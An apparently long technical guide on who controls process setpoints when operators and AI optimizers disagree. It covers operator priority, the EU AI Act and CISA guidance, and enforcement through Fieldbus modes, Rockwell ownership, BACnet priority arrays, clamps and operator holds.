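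The control system can't distinguish between kinds of disagreement when an operator enters a value. It receives the same entry, 146 °C, from an operator who has seen the product darken and from one who has misread a laboratory result. The plant therefore needs one default for all disagreements, and it should suit the case where an error does the most harm. For a loop like TC-101, that favours operator priority. The plant can sort good overrides from bad ones afterwards by asking operators for their reasons.

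### The dispute over operator priority

The usual argument for giving operators priority begins with their local knowledge. An operator can see the colour of the product, hear a pump cavitating or know that a maintenance crew has left a valve half shut. The plant can give the optimizer some of this information, and should install a colour meter if colour matters often enough. But added sensors only help with faults that somebody has already thought of, and operators are most useful for the faults that nobody has.

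Responsibility also counts in the operator's favour. If managers will ask the shift operator to explain a ruined batch, the operator should have had the means to prevent it. The engineers who chose the clamps and the managers who bought the optimizer share the responsibility, and they may know about costs elsewhere on the site that the operator can't see. That is a good reason for managers to set the rules in advance and review what operators do, but not for software to overrule the only responsible person present.

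An operator who has to ask permission also loses time while the product degrades. The optimizer reacts faster than a person, but only to disturbances it can measure. Where danger develops faster than a person can respond, the plant should rely on the safety system rather than on the operator or the optimizer.

Unlimited override has two main drawbacks. Each hour that a loop runs at an operator's setpoint may give up some of the saving that justified the optimizer. An override can also become routine, so that every shift holds TC-101 at 148 °C because the previous shift did. Both drawbacks matter, but a plant can count its overrides, estimate what each one costs and ask about the expensive ones. Removing the override may do more harm, because operators who can't correct one setpoint have a reason to switch off the whole optimizer.

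Operator errors under stress are harder to address. An operator facing dozens of alarms may well enter a bad setpoint. Experiments in simulated control rooms give some idea of how much software can help. *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which 47 participants dealt with a series of process upsets in a simulated formaldehyde plant. One group had an AI system that detected deviations and recommended specific actions and values, and the other worked without it. The data came from questionnaires, eye tracking, smartwatches and simulator logs. In the scenarios tested, the AI support reduced perceived workload and improved participants' situational awareness, meaning their grasp of what the plant was doing.

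Abbas and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment on abnormal procedures in nuclear plants, with 32 graduate students whose backgrounds resembled those of new operators. Decision support cut both their errors and their decision time by 25 per cent. Both experiments tested advice, and neither measured how often people were right to override software that was already in control. They support giving a stressed operator a good recommendation, but they are weak evidence for letting the optimizer overrule that operator. Students may also need more help than experienced staff.

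In a proposed extension of this framework, automated intervention begins when the system detects a rising task load or predicts that the operator is likely to fail. The software could ask the operator to approve automating the recovery, which would leave the final decision with the operator. If approval were not required, authority would pass to the software during a plant upset, when its sensors and model are most likely to be wrong.

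The opposite worry is that operators will override too little. People who rarely run a plant by hand get worse at it, so operators may gradually become less able to use their right to override well. Regular practice is the obvious remedy, and plants will probably have to schedule it, because operators seldom need to take over from a good optimizer.

On balance, operator priority is the better default for a single setpoint, with clamps on the optimizer and a regular review of any values operators are holding. The case for operator priority is weaker on loops where an operator's mistake could do as much harm as the optimizer's. On those loops, the plant can also restrict the values operators may enter or require a second person to confirm them.

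### What Google's operators could do

Google's 2018 data-centre cooling system combined clamps with operator priority, but operators had priority over the optimizer as a whole rather than over each setpoint. Gamble and Gao describe three kinds of control that people kept over the software.

Operators defined the safety constraints, and the cloud software checked its own actions against them. Google also confined the optimizer to a narrower operating range than it might have used, accepting smaller energy savings in exchange for more safety and reliability. Google planned to widen the range as the technology matured.

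The local control system then checked each instruction again, against its own constraints. This separate check is useful because an error in the cloud software or the connection can't by itself push the plant outside the local limits. But both checks test only whether a value is permissible. If TC-101 had the same arrangement, 150 °C would pass both while the product darkened.

Operators could leave AI control at any time. The plant then returned smoothly to the rules and heuristics that had run it before, to avoid sudden changes. If the AI violated a safety constraint, the system automatically switched to a neutral state. Gamble and Gao also list a human override that is always available and supersedes any action by the AI.

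This is a strong guarantee that people can stop the optimizer, but it doesn't cover an operator who wants to control one setpoint manually and leave the rest to the AI. Suppose an optimizer controls twelve setpoints and saves €60 an hour, spread evenly among them. An operator who exits for an eight-hour shift because of one doubtful setpoint gives up €480. Taking over only that setpoint would give up about €40. The difference also matters for safety, because an operator with a mild doubt will hesitate to use an exit that expensive.

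Gamble and Gao don't explain whether the override could apply to a single setpoint, whether it lasted beyond the next five-minute cycle, or who could return control to the AI. Google may have had good answers, but a plant that copies the published description will have to work out its own. The optimizer will also need a signal showing which setpoint the operator is holding, so that it doesn't set the other eleven as if it could still change that one.

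### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. Broadly, the people overseeing such a system must be able to understand its limits, override its output and stop it.

The article doesn't apply yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the obligations for high-risk systems. They now begin on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in listed areas, which include critical infrastructure, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by EU product-safety law. A system already in service before the relevant date stays exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards. High-risk systems intended for public authorities, which might include some municipal waterworks, must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design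 changes.

Most setpoint optimizers will probably fall outside the high-risk class. The critical-infrastructure category covers only digital infrastructure, road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, so it would normally exclude a chemical plant with a loop like TC-101. It could include a data centre or a district-heating plant, but the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) limit the category to companies that a member state has formally identified as critical entities.

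The AI must also be a safety component. Under the amended definition, a component qualifies if its function is to prevent or reduce danger to people or property, or if its failure would put them at risk. The European Union excludes some AI, including systems used solely for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation, unless their failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety. A vendor therefore can't exempt its product just by calling it an optimizer.

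An optimizer that sets the supply temperature of a district-heating network is not a safety component if its worst possible setpoint only wastes fuel. If a bad setpoint could burst a pipe and nothing else would prevent the burst, the exception probably applies. The law firm DLA Piper similarly distinguishes AI that optimizes industrial energy use, where failure may only reduce efficiency, from AI that detects dangerous overheating and triggers a shutdown.

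The European Commission advises assessors to consider whether a redundant or backup system could prevent the harm. A separate trip that works whatever values the optimizer writes is good engineering, and under this advice it is also the best argument that the optimizer isn't a safety component. Removing the trip because the optimizer had never come near the limit would weaken both the plant's protection and that argument.

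The Commission's examples leave some doubt about whether software that writes setpoints directly is included. The draft guidelines exclude a traffic platform that analyses flow without directly triggering changes, but they include AI that monitors traffic and adjusts the lights. A closed-loop optimizer serves the same purpose as the excluded platform, but it also has direct control, like the AI that adjusts the lights. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page gives no example of a setpoint optimizer. The closest is software that optimizes an electricity grid by forecasting demand, which the Commission excludes because other systems handle the core safety functions.

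Requiring an operator's approval doesn't change the classification by itself, because the draft guidelines base it on the system's intended purpose. The guidelines date from May 2026, before the amending law, and the European Commission (2026) describes them as non-binding and leaves authoritative interpretation to the EU's Court of Justice. The Commission has said it will adopt a final version by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy, a compliance-software vendor. Until the rules are clearer, a company in one of the listed sectors should write down why it thinks its optimizer is or isn't a safety component, and which independent protection that conclusion relies on.

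### What the joint security guidance recommends

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* gives more directly useful advice. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published it on 3 December 2025 with the FBI, the National Security Agency and partner agencies in Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Operational technology means the computers and devices that monitor and control physical processes, including a DCS. The guidance is voluntary and addresses owners and operators of critical infrastructure, but most of it would suit any process plant.

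The agencies hold that humans are ultimately responsible for functional safety. They advise owners to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, and they warn that problems with AI that directly influences control can escalate before operators notice them. Every process that uses AI should be able to revert to ordinary automation or manual control. Owners should also set thresholds at which the plant stops using the AI, for example when its outputs fall below a required level of performance.

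Several of the recommendations from CISA and its partners are relevant to the problems with TC-101. Logs should record the AI under its own identity, separate from people and other machines, which would prevent the shared accounts that make an overwrite hard to trace. Vendor contracts should specify when AI features can be disabled and give the operator control over disabling them. CISA and its partners also recommend clear procedures for interventions, and training that maintains manual skills and teaches staff to check AI output against other evidence, including their own senses.

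A plant has to decide what "human in the loop" means before it can use the phrase. If operators had to approve every write, an optimizer with twelve setpoints and a five-minute cycle would generate 3,456 requests a day. No operator could consider them all properly, and Google's operators had already found a milder version too much work. For AI that actively updates control logic, the guidance suggests a more practical approach, in which safety thresholds, readings from other sensors or changes of state determine when a person has to step in. This is close to the rule of consent for large moves. The guidance doesn't settle whose value stands when an operator and an optimizer write to the same setpoint, so a plant could follow all of it and still have the conflict on TC-101.

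Some vendors expect a similar division of work. MIT Technology Review Insights' *Pairing industrial AI autonomy and human control* (2026), an article produced in partnership with the industrial-software company AVEVA, quotes AVEVA's chief product officer, Rob McGreevy. He expects AI agents to work mostly as advisers for the foreseeable future, with full autonomy only in narrow, highly repetitive tasks. The article predicts that people will spend less time approving routine actions and more time defining acceptable limits. Optimizers may be among the first systems to test that prediction, because writing a setpoint every five minutes is a narrow, repetitive task. That shift would also make it more important to decide who may change the limits.

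### A sample authority statement

A plant can put its decision on one page for each loop, or for each group of similar loops. The statement should name roles rather than individuals, and an operator should be able to read it in a minute. For TC-101 it might read:

| Action | Who may do it, and on what terms |
|---|---|
| Take the setpoint | The console operator on shift, at any time and without permission. The operator records a reason once there is time. |
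| Hold it | The console operator on shift. The optimizer may display a different value but may not write it. The outgoing and incoming operators review the hold together at each shift change. |
| Release it | The console operator on shift or the shift supervisor. The optimizer, its vendor and a software restart may not release it. |
| Change the optimizer's clamps, now 140 and 155 °C | The production manager, on the advice of the process engineer. Operators who disagree with the optimizer take the setpoint instead of narrowing the clamps. |
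| Settle a lasting disagreement about cost | The process engineer, on the next working day. The operator's value stands until then. |
| Bypass or change the trip at 170 °C | Neither the operator nor the optimizer. The site's safety procedure governs any work on the trip. |

The control system has to enforce the statement by rejecting forbidden writes, and the plant needs separate rules for bringing the optimizer back after a release.

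Later edits to the statement should go through management of change, the formal review that process plants use for equipment changes. Suppose a process engineer adds a line that lets the optimizer release any hold after eight hours, to clear holds that operators have forgotten. This routine-looking edit would also let the optimizer return degrading product to 150 °C, which the hazard analysis lists as unsafe control action UCA-1. An engineer editing the document alone may miss the problem, but a reviewer who checks the new line against the hazard analysis will see it.

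The review also has to keep the statement, the DCS configuration and the operators' training consistent. If only the statement changes, operators will trust a protection that the control system doesn't provide. A software update can also cause a mismatch if it changes what the optimizer does after a restart and nobody updates the statement.

In the European Union, an edit can also have legal consequences. For instance, giving the optimizer the job of preventing overheating would change its purpose from saving money to protecting people or equipment. In a sector the AI Act covers, that could make the optimizer a safety component. An older system could also lose its exemption if its design changed significantly after the Act's start date.

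## Protecting setpoints from unauthorized writes

Under the authority statement for TC-101, the optimizer may not write to a setpoint that an operator is holding. Its developers can program this rule into it, but a bug or an update could break the rule, so the control system should refuse or ignore the forbidden writes. Control systems can do this through loop modes, ownership, command priority, and limits on the optimizer's connection. None of these stops every unwanted write, and most plants will need at least two.

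### Modes and the remote-cascade input

Foundation Fieldbus is a standard for networked instruments that can run control loops themselves. Under this standard, the operator enters a value in the loop's ordinary setpoint, SP, while the supervisory computer writes to a separate input, RCAS_IN. Rosemount's *Foundation Fieldbus Blocks* (2000) describes a PID block that uses the operator's value in automatic mode and the value in RCAS_IN in remote cascade mode.

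The mode has four fields. For a Fieldbus version of TC-101, they might read:

| Field | Meaning | Normal running | Just after the temperature sensor fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | The mode that somebody has requested | Remote cascade | Remote cascade |
| Actual | The mode the block is in | Remote cascade | Manual |
| Permitted | The modes that somebody may request | Manual, automatic, remote cascade | Manual, automatic, remote cascade |
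| Normal | The loop's usual mode, stored for reference | Remote cascade | Remote cascade |

When the sensor fails, Rosemount's block switches to manual automatically. Its target mode stays at remote cascade unless engineers have selected an option that changes it too.

An engineer can also gain some protection by removing remote cascade from the permitted field. Nobody can then request that mode, which closes the RCAS_IN route for as long as needed, such as during a start-up. NI's *Fieldbus Parameters (in alphabetical order)* lists the field as writable, but a shorter NI guide says the manufacturer defines it, so engineers should check what their own instruments allow.

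For a shorter intervention, the operator moves the loop to automatic. The darkening product would then go like this:

| Time | Event | Actual mode | Value in RCAS_IN | Setpoint in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | The optimizer writes 150 °C | Remote cascade | 150 °C | 150 °C |
| 10:02 | The operator selects automatic and enters 146 °C | Automatic | 150 °C | 146 °C |
| 10:05 | The optimizer writes 150.5 °C | Automatic | 150.5 °C | 146 °C |
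| 10:10 | The optimizer writes 151 °C | Automatic | 151 °C | 146 °C |

The writes at 10:05 and 10:10 succeed, in the sense that the block stores them in RCAS_IN. They have no effect on the tank because the loop doesn't use that input in automatic. The operator's 146 °C stays in force however often the optimizer writes, and the protection works even if the optimizer never notices that the mode has changed. (One setpoint-tracking option can copy RCAS_IN into the setpoint outside remote cascade, so engineers should check that it is off.)

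An optimizer that writes straight to SP bypasses all of this. The optimizer then works only when the loop is in automatic, so no mode keeps the PID controller running while shutting the optimizer out. TC-101 is one such loop in the inventory of writers. Its operator can shut out the optimizer only by switching to manual and controlling the temperature by hand.

An optimizer with write access to the target mode can also get around the protection by switching the loop back to remote cascade. Fieldbus also has a remote-output mode, in which a computer sets the loop output through an input called ROUT_IN. According to NI, this mode bypasses the setpoint's absolute and rate limits on the block that drives a valve. Engineers should remove remote-output mode from the permitted field unless the optimizer needs it.

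Fieldbus blocks have a parameter for access rights, but NI and Rosemount devices don't enforce it. NI describes it as information for operator-interface software. Rosemount says it is meant to control access by host computers and local panels, but that the device does not use it. An engineer who finds the parameter set to deny the optimizer access could easily, but mistakenly, conclude that the loop is safe. With both makers' devices, another part of the system has to block unauthorized writes.

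### Ownership

A loop's ownership setting, which is separate from its mode, determines whether the loop takes its setpoint from the operator or from a program. An operator can use it to stop the optimizer from changing the setpoint while leaving the loop in automatic.

PIDE, a PID instruction from the US industrial controller maker Rockwell Automation, has separate setpoints for programs and operators. Rockwell Automation's *Operating Modes* explains that, in automatic mode, the instruction uses SPProg under Program control and SPOper under Operator control. If the operator of TC-101 takes ownership and enters 146 °C, the optimizer can keep writing 150 °C to SPProg with no effect. When a program is the owner, the instruction likewise ignores the operator's requests to change the mode.

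Either party can request ownership for itself or for the other. Rockwell Automation's *Program/Operator Control* sets out what happens when the requests conflict:

| Request from the program | Request from the operator | Resulting owner |
|---|---|---|
| None | Operator control | Operator |
| Program control, held on | Operator control | Program |
| Operator control, held on | Program control | Operator |
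| Both, held on | Either | Operator |

A program that holds its request for control on can lock the operator out. Rockwell Automation recommends this for automatic start-ups, when an operator might take over the loop by accident. In its example, the program clears the request when the start-up ends. An optimizer has no such end point, so if an integrator copies the example and leaves the request on, the operator can never take over the loop.

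In a plant with operator priority, the optimizer's program should make its request briefly and then clear it. As a stronger safeguard, engineers can make an operator's hold switch on the program's request for Operator control (last row of the table), which takes priority even if a fault leaves the optimizer's request on.

Rockwell's newer process controllers recognise more owners. Rockwell Automation's *Process Command Source (PCMDSRC)* ranks nine command sources, from a hardwired hand control at the top to an ordinary operator at the bottom. Operators and programs can also lock their ownership. For the sources that matter most to an optimizer, the ranking works out as follows:

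| Current owner | Can the operator take over? | Can a program take over? | Can an External source take over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator, unlocked | Already the owner | Yes | Yes |
| Operator, locked | Already the owner | No | Only if engineers allow it |
| Program, unlocked | Yes | Already the owner | Yes |
| Program, locked | No | Already the owner | Only if engineers allow it |
| External | Not while External keeps it | Not while External keeps it | Already the owner |
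| Maintenance | No | No | No |

External, the category for logic outside the controller, such as a supervisory system, is unsuitable for the optimizer on TC-101 because it ranks above the operator. It is safer to pass the optimizer's value through the controller's own logic, so that the optimizer counts as a program, and to leave External disabled, as it is by default. The engineers should also disable the program lock, which is available by default. The instruction replaces an invalid combination of settings with the nearest valid one, so they should read the settings back afterwards.

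An operator who takes a loop also has to lock it, or a program can take it straight back. When the controller restarts, the instruction clears the lock and, by default, gives the loop to the operator unlocked, so the optimizer's next request can succeed. The authority statement for TC-101 forbids a software restart from releasing a hold, so the plant would have to store the hold somewhere else as well.

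If the optimizer should never adjust a loop, engineers can permanently reserve its setpoint for the operator. Rockwell Automation's *Process Proportional + Integral + Derivative (PPID)* includes an option for this, which applies no matter who owns the rest of the loop.

Honeywell's *Advanced Process Manager Control Functions and Algorithms* (2003) describes an older equivalent, the mode attribute. If the attribute is Operator, the operator can supply the loop's setpoint, output and mode. If it is Program, a program can supply them, and the console shows "P-" beside the mode. The console's NORM button restores a loop's preset mode and attribute, so pressing it once returns the loop to the program if the preset attribute is Program.

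The attribute is for programs that act occasionally, such as start-up sequences. A computer that controls continuously, as an optimizer does, can use a separate access level that covers the setpoint, output and mode. Under Honeywell's supervisory option, the loop takes its setpoint from this computer in cascade mode, so an operator shuts the computer out by switching to automatic, as in Fieldbus, rather than by changing the attribute.

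When an operator asks to return a loop to cascade, the system sets a request flag, and the mode changes only when the computer responds. Honeywell says the computer should switch a loop to cascade only after detecting this flag, but that is an instruction to the computer's programmer, and a faulty optimizer might not follow it. Plants with this system should test whether the optimizer can put a loop into cascade when no operator has requested it.

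Honeywell's system also lets plant logic hold a loop in a chosen mode, which neither operators nor programs can change during the hold. This could keep TC-101 in automatic when an analyser has failed, for example. However, both programs and operators can switch the feature off, so it does not protect against an optimizer with access to that setting.

### The BACnet priority array

In BACnet, the building automation standard, a commandable setpoint keeps the operator's value and the optimizer's value at the same time. Each such setpoint has a priority array of 16 slots, in which 1 is the highest priority and 16 the lowest. The device stores a written value in the slot for the priority level specified in the write, or in slot 16 if none is specified. It uses the value in the highest-priority slot that isn't empty. An empty slot contains NULL, so a writer releases its command by writing NULL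 at its own level. If all 16 slots are empty, the device uses a fallback value called the relinquish default, as the OPC Foundation explains.

The standard reserves levels 1 and 2 for life safety, level 5 for critical equipment control, and level 8 for a manual operator. Johnson Controls' *Command Priority Levels* (2022), which covers the company's building-control software, leaves level 10 for users to define and assigns level 15 to schedules. An optimizer at level 10 therefore ranks below operators and above schedules.

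Suppose a data centre has a chilled-water setpoint with a relinquish default of 7 °C. The optimizer writes at level 10 every five minutes. At 14:07 an operator sees a row of servers getting hot and commands colder water at level 8:

| Time | Write | Slot 8 | Slot 10 | Setpoint in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14:05 | The optimizer writes 8 °C at level 10 | NULL | 8 °C | 8 °C |
| 14:07 | The operator writes 6.5 °C at level 8 | 6.5 °C | 8 °C | 6.5 °C |
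| 14:10 | The optimizer writes 8.5 °C at level 10 | 6.5 °C | 8.5 °C | 6.5 °C |
| 14:40 | The optimizer writes 9 °C at level 10 | 6.5 °C | 9 °C | 6.5 °C |
| 14:42 | The operator writes NULL at level 8 | NULL | 9 °C | 9 °C |
| 15:00 | The optimizer shuts down and writes NULL at level 10 | NULL | NULL | 7 °C |

The array works as intended from 14:07 to 14:42. The operator's value stays in force through seven optimizer writes, and nobody has to change a mode or stop the optimizer.

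When the operator releases the override, the setpoint jumps to 9 °C, because slot 10 holds that value by then. This can still surprise an operator who expects the setpoint to return to 8 °C, where it was before the override, or to the default of 7 °C. The operator's screen should therefore show the value in the next occupied slot before the operator confirms the release.

The last row applies only if the optimizer shuts down in an orderly way. If it crashes at 15:00 without writing NULL, slot 10 still holds 9 °C and the device continues to use that value. The device uses the relinquish default only when every slot is empty, so the default doesn't protect the plant when the optimizer crashes.

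#### An optimizer at level 8

If an integrator configures the optimizer to write at level 8, the optimizer and the operator share a slot, and each new write replaces the last. If the operator writes 6.5 °C at 14:07 and the optimizer writes 8.5 °C at 14:10, the operator's setpoint lasts only three minutes, even though both writes followed the rules of the building's priority scheme.

This mistake is easy to make during commissioning. If a technician has left a manual command in slot 8, the optimizer's writes at level 10 have no effect, and the quickest fix is to raise the optimizer to level 8. A reviewer who finds an optimizer at that level should ask whether something like this happened.

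Sharing a slot also makes releases unreliable. An operator's NULL write at level 8 clears whatever is in the slot, including the optimizer's latest value. The setpoint then takes its value from the next occupied slot, perhaps a schedule at level 15, until the optimizer writes again. The optimizer's commands may also appear on screen under the label "manual operator", so an investigator could mistake its 8.5 °C setpoint for one that a person entered.

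An optimizer at level 7 or a higher-priority level would be worse, because the operator's command at level 8 would go into its slot but have no effect while the optimizer's command was active.

#### An operator entry that nobody releases

If the operator in the example goes home without releasing the 6.5 °C value, it stays in slot 8. Prairie View A&M University's *Operator Command Priority*, help text for a building-control system, likewise explains that the control program cannot command a point under operator priority until somebody releases it.

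Over 90 days, the optimizer would write to the setpoint 25,920 times with no effect, and the chillers would make colder water than necessary throughout. The device would normally still acknowledge each write, so a manager might conclude that the optimizer doesn't save any energy.

The optimizer can detect this by reading the setpoint in use after each write, and reading the priority array if the setpoint differs from the value it wrote. Engineers can also list every setpoint with a value in slot 8 and ask the operators about any value that has been there for more than a shift. They shouldn't clear the old entries in bulk, because some will be there for good reasons, and clearing an entry makes the setpoint jump to the next value in the priority array.

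#### Limits of the array

Each writer sets the priority level of its own command. Any device on the network that can write to the setpoint can generally do so at level 8 or level 1, so the priority array resolves conflicts between writers that use the right level but does little about one that doesn't. Building-management software can restrict its own users. Siemens' *Command Priorities and Priority Arrays* describes a system in which users can command or release only the levels their privileges allow. These restrictions don't apply to an optimizer that writes directly to the device, because its commands don't pass through the software.

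Engineers should also check that the device has the levels they have chosen. Beckhoff's *Command prioritization*, which covers building controllers, describes one family of function blocks that has only five of the 16 levels. A setpoint that isn't commandable has no priority array, so setting level 10 in the optimizer's configuration doesn't protect it.

### Limits on the optimizer's connection

Modes, ownership and priority determine whose value the loop uses. Engineers can also limit what the optimizer's connection can reach and which values the control system accepts from it.

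The simplest limit is a list of permitted tags, the names outside software uses for values in the control system. In the earlier example, the optimizer's configuration included twelve setpoints, but its account could write to every loop on the unit. The list should restrict the account to those twelve. It has to be on the control system's side of the connection, in the server or in a gateway, because a list inside the optimizer would fail if the optimizer did.

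OPC UA, the newer generation of the OPC standards, can restrict which setpoints an optimizer may write. Its servers can set write permission separately for each variable and each class of user. If the optimizer's account tries to write to a variable outside its permissions, the server rejects the write and returns an error. The optimizer's software can then raise an alarm, and the server can log the attempt. The optimizer needs its own account because the server can't distinguish between two users who log in under the same name.

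Permissions should cover individual values within a loop, as well as whole loops. For the Fieldbus version of TC-101, the optimizer's account needs to read the temperature, the setpoint and the actual mode, and to write RCAS_IN. It should have no write access to SP, the target and permitted modes, the output, the tuning constants or the setpoint limits. These restrictions prevent the optimizer from bypassing RCAS_IN, which is the main gap in the protection that modes give.

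Permissions don't limit when an account writes or what value it writes. An account allowed to write to RCAS_IN can set it to 150 °C or 1,500 °C at any time.

#### Clamps

Clamps keep out-of-range setpoints, such as 1,500, from taking effect. The controller should enforce clamps even if the optimizer has its own, because a fault that makes the optimizer produce a bad value may also disable its check on that value. The local controls in Google's cooling system likewise rechecked each instruction from the optimizer.

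If an update makes the optimizer send temperatures in degrees Fahrenheit, it will write 302 to TC-101 when the intended setpoint is 150 °C. A clamp at 155 °C reduces this to 155 and protects the equipment, but the tank is then 5 °C hotter than intended. For a value that far outside the range, it is better to reject the write, keep the last good value and raise an alarm. The clamp can then handle small excursions, such as 155.4.

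The logic should accept a value only if it lies between the limits of 140 and 155. If it instead rejects values above 155 or below 140, it will let through NaN ("not a number"), a special value that a failed calculation can produce. A computer treats every greater-than or less-than comparison with NaN as false, so it won't find NaN to be outside the limits, but it won't find it to be between them either.

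Loops usually have their own setpoint limits, but these may not apply to the optimizer. Honeywell's system applies them to setpoints from a supervisory computer. In Fieldbus, NI defines them as limits on operator entries, and they apply in remote cascade only if engineers select the "Obey SP Limits" option. Rosemount doesn't include this option among the six control options it lists for its PID block. An engineer can check whether such a block applies the limits by isolating the valve, writing a value just outside the limits to RCAS_IN, and reading back the setpoint.

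Where the loop's limits apply to everyone, they can also block changes that operators need to make. The clamps for TC-101 are 140 and 155 °C, but an operator may have a good reason to cool the tank to 130 °C. The plant can keep the wider range for operators by putting a separate limiter in the DCS, between the optimizer's connection and RCAS_IN, so that only the optimizer's values pass through it.

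Anyone who can change a clamp can remove its protection. Some Fieldbus devices have a write lock that prevents changes to the configuration of any block. On NI's device, an alarm is active whenever the lock is off, and a stricter version of the lock requires someone to set a switch on the back.

#### Rate-of-change limits

A rate limit restricts how fast the setpoint can move. At 0.1 °C per minute, a faulty optimizer would need 50 minutes to take TC-101 from 150 °C to its upper clamp at 155 °C. An operator has a fair chance of noticing in that time.

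The rate limit doesn't protect the operator's own change, however. If the optimizer replaces the operator's 146 °C with 150 °C, the limit spreads the increase over 40 minutes. The product still spoils, a little later, and the overwrite is hard to find in the records because it is gradual.

A rate limit on the loop itself can also slow the operator down. An operator who lowers TC-101 from 150 to 146 °C would wait 40 minutes for the setpoint to get there while the product darkened. Because heat damages this product, engineers could limit only setpoint increases. Many controllers have separate limits for upward and downward moves.

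NI defines Fieldbus rate limits as working in automatic mode, where the operator's entries take effect, and doesn't extend them to the values the optimizer sends through RCAS_IN. The limiter in the DCS is therefore the better place for the optimizer's rate limit too.

Default settings need checking as well. In Rockwell Automation's newer PID instruction, the rate limits default to zero, which means unlimited, and the upper setpoint limit defaults to 100. If nobody changed these for TC-101, the controller would reduce any request for 150 °C to 100 °C and let the setpoint jump there at once.

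### Choosing a combination

| Mechanism | What it blocks | What it lets through |
|---|---|---|
| Modes with a remote-cascade input | Every value the optimizer writes to that input while the loop is in automatic or manual | Writes to the ordinary setpoint or the mode, and any value while the loop is in remote cascade |
| Ownership | Setpoints from a party that doesn't own the loop | A program that can take or lock ownership, and writes to the operator's own setpoint |
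| Priority array | Commands at a lower priority than the active one | Commands at the same or a higher priority, including from a writer that uses the wrong level |
| Permitted tags and write permissions | Writes to any loop or setting outside the list | Any value, at any time, to a listed tag |
| Clamps and rate limits | Extreme values and sudden jumps | A wrong value within the limits, such as 150 °C while the product darkens |

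Permissions, rate limits and clamps can't determine which value to use when an operator and an optimizer choose different permissible values, so every plant also needs modes, ownership or priority. These depend on permissions, because an optimizer that can write anywhere can bypass them.

For a DCS, the best combination is usually remote cascade with write permissions and a limiter:

1. The optimizer has its own account, which can write only to the remote-cascade inputs of the loops on its list.
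2. A limiter in the DCS rejects wild values, clamps the rest and restricts their rate of change before they reach the loop.
3. The operator takes a setpoint by switching the loop to automatic and entering a value.
4. Only operators can switch the loop back to remote cascade.

Operators already know how to change a mode, the mode is visible on the console, and the PID controller keeps running. On a system built around ownership, such as Rockwell's, an operator lock can replace step 3, with External and the program lock disabled.

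In some plants, the optimizer already writes to ordinary setpoints, as on TC-101, or the loops have no remote-cascade input. Switching to automatic doesn't protect the setpoint in either case. Engineers can instead have the optimizer write to a spare tag, add DCS logic that copies the value to the setpoint only while no operator is holding it, and remove the optimizer account's access to the setpoint. This takes some engineering work and a new test of the loop, but it's much safer than relying on the optimizer to check whether an operator is holding the setpoint.

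For a building or a data-centre cooling plant that runs on BACnet, the priority array should be the first safeguard. Operators write at level 8, the optimizer at level 10 and schedules at level 15, while the life-safety and equipment-protection levels keep priority over all three. The relinquish default should be a value the plant could run on for days. Because any device can claim any level, the optimizer should reach the network through a gateway that passes only level 10 writes to listed setpoints. The local controller then applies the clamps and rate limits.

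If a chiller's setpoint isn't commandable, engineers can create a commandable setpoint in the local controller and have its program copy the winning value to the chiller. Operators and the optimizer both write to the new setpoint, and the gateway blocks the optimizer from writing to the original. Operators' screens also have to point to the new setpoint, because the program would soon overwrite any value entered in the original.

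## Making an operator's change hold

When the optimizer writes to a spare tag and the DCS copies its values to the loop, the DCS has to stop copying as soon as an operator takes over the setpoint. The usual signal is an operator hold, a flag stored with the setpoint that blocks the optimizer's values until somebody releases it. The hold is explicit if the operator sets the flag with a button, and inferred if the system sets it after finding a setpoint value that the optimizer didn't write.

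### Explicit and inferred holds

Siemens' *Operator Task for Desigo Automation* describes an explicit hold for building equipment. A person commands an output during maintenance and chooses how long the command lasts (30 minutes by default). The software writes the value at level 8 of the BACnet priority array. The nearest equivalent in predictive control is to "drop" a setpoint, which takes it away from the controller and leaves the rest running. According to Boder, most plants let operators do this with non-critical variables.

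A button leaves little doubt about what the operator meant. It also works when the operator wants to keep the present value. Suppose TC-101 is at 150 °C and the operator expects the optimizer to raise it to 152. Pressing the button keeps it at 150, whereas a system that looks for changed values would not respond, because the value hasn't changed.

Busy operators forget to press "Hold". Suppose the product is darkening at 10:02 when a pump alarm sounds on the next unit. The operator types 146 and turns to the pump without pressing "Hold", so at 10:05 the optimizer overwrites the value with 150. More training may reduce such lapses but won't end them, because operators only had to type the value before the optimizer was installed.

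With an inferred hold, the operator just has to type 146. The system will sometimes hold a value that the operator meant as a starting point and was happy for the optimizer to change. On TC-101, a needless hold costs only about €5 an hour by the earlier figures.

Holds that start without the operator's knowledge are a bigger problem. A home-lighting program called Adaptive Lighting adjusts lamps through the day and leaves a lamp alone once somebody has changed it by hand. In the forum thread *Adaptive Lighting + Physical Switch*, a user turned this feature on and found that the automatic adjustment never came back. According to the documentation, the user could restore it by switching the lamp off and on or by sending the program a special command, but the user didn't know how to send the command. An operator could easily be in the same position with a setpoint.

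A plant can combine inferred and explicit holds. When an operator types a value, the system sets a hold and immediately shows it on the screen with a release button beside it. A separate hold button lets the operator keep the present value. Loops in remote cascade need less of this, because the operator has to switch them to automatic anyway and that mode then acts as the hold. Inferring a hold from a typed value is most useful where the optimizer writes to the ordinary setpoint, as on TC-101.

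### Detecting a change the optimizer didn't make

The optimizer can run the following check at the start of each cycle:

```
for each setpoint without a hold:
    current  = setpoint read back from the controller
    expected = last value the controller accepted from the optimizer
    if a rate limit is still moving the setpoint:
        expected = value it should have reached by now
    changes  = event-log entries for this setpoint since the last check

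    if an operator made any of the changes:      set the hold
    else if |current - expected| <= tolerance:   no hold
    else if a program made the latest change:    don't write; report it
    else (the log gives no source):              set the hold
```

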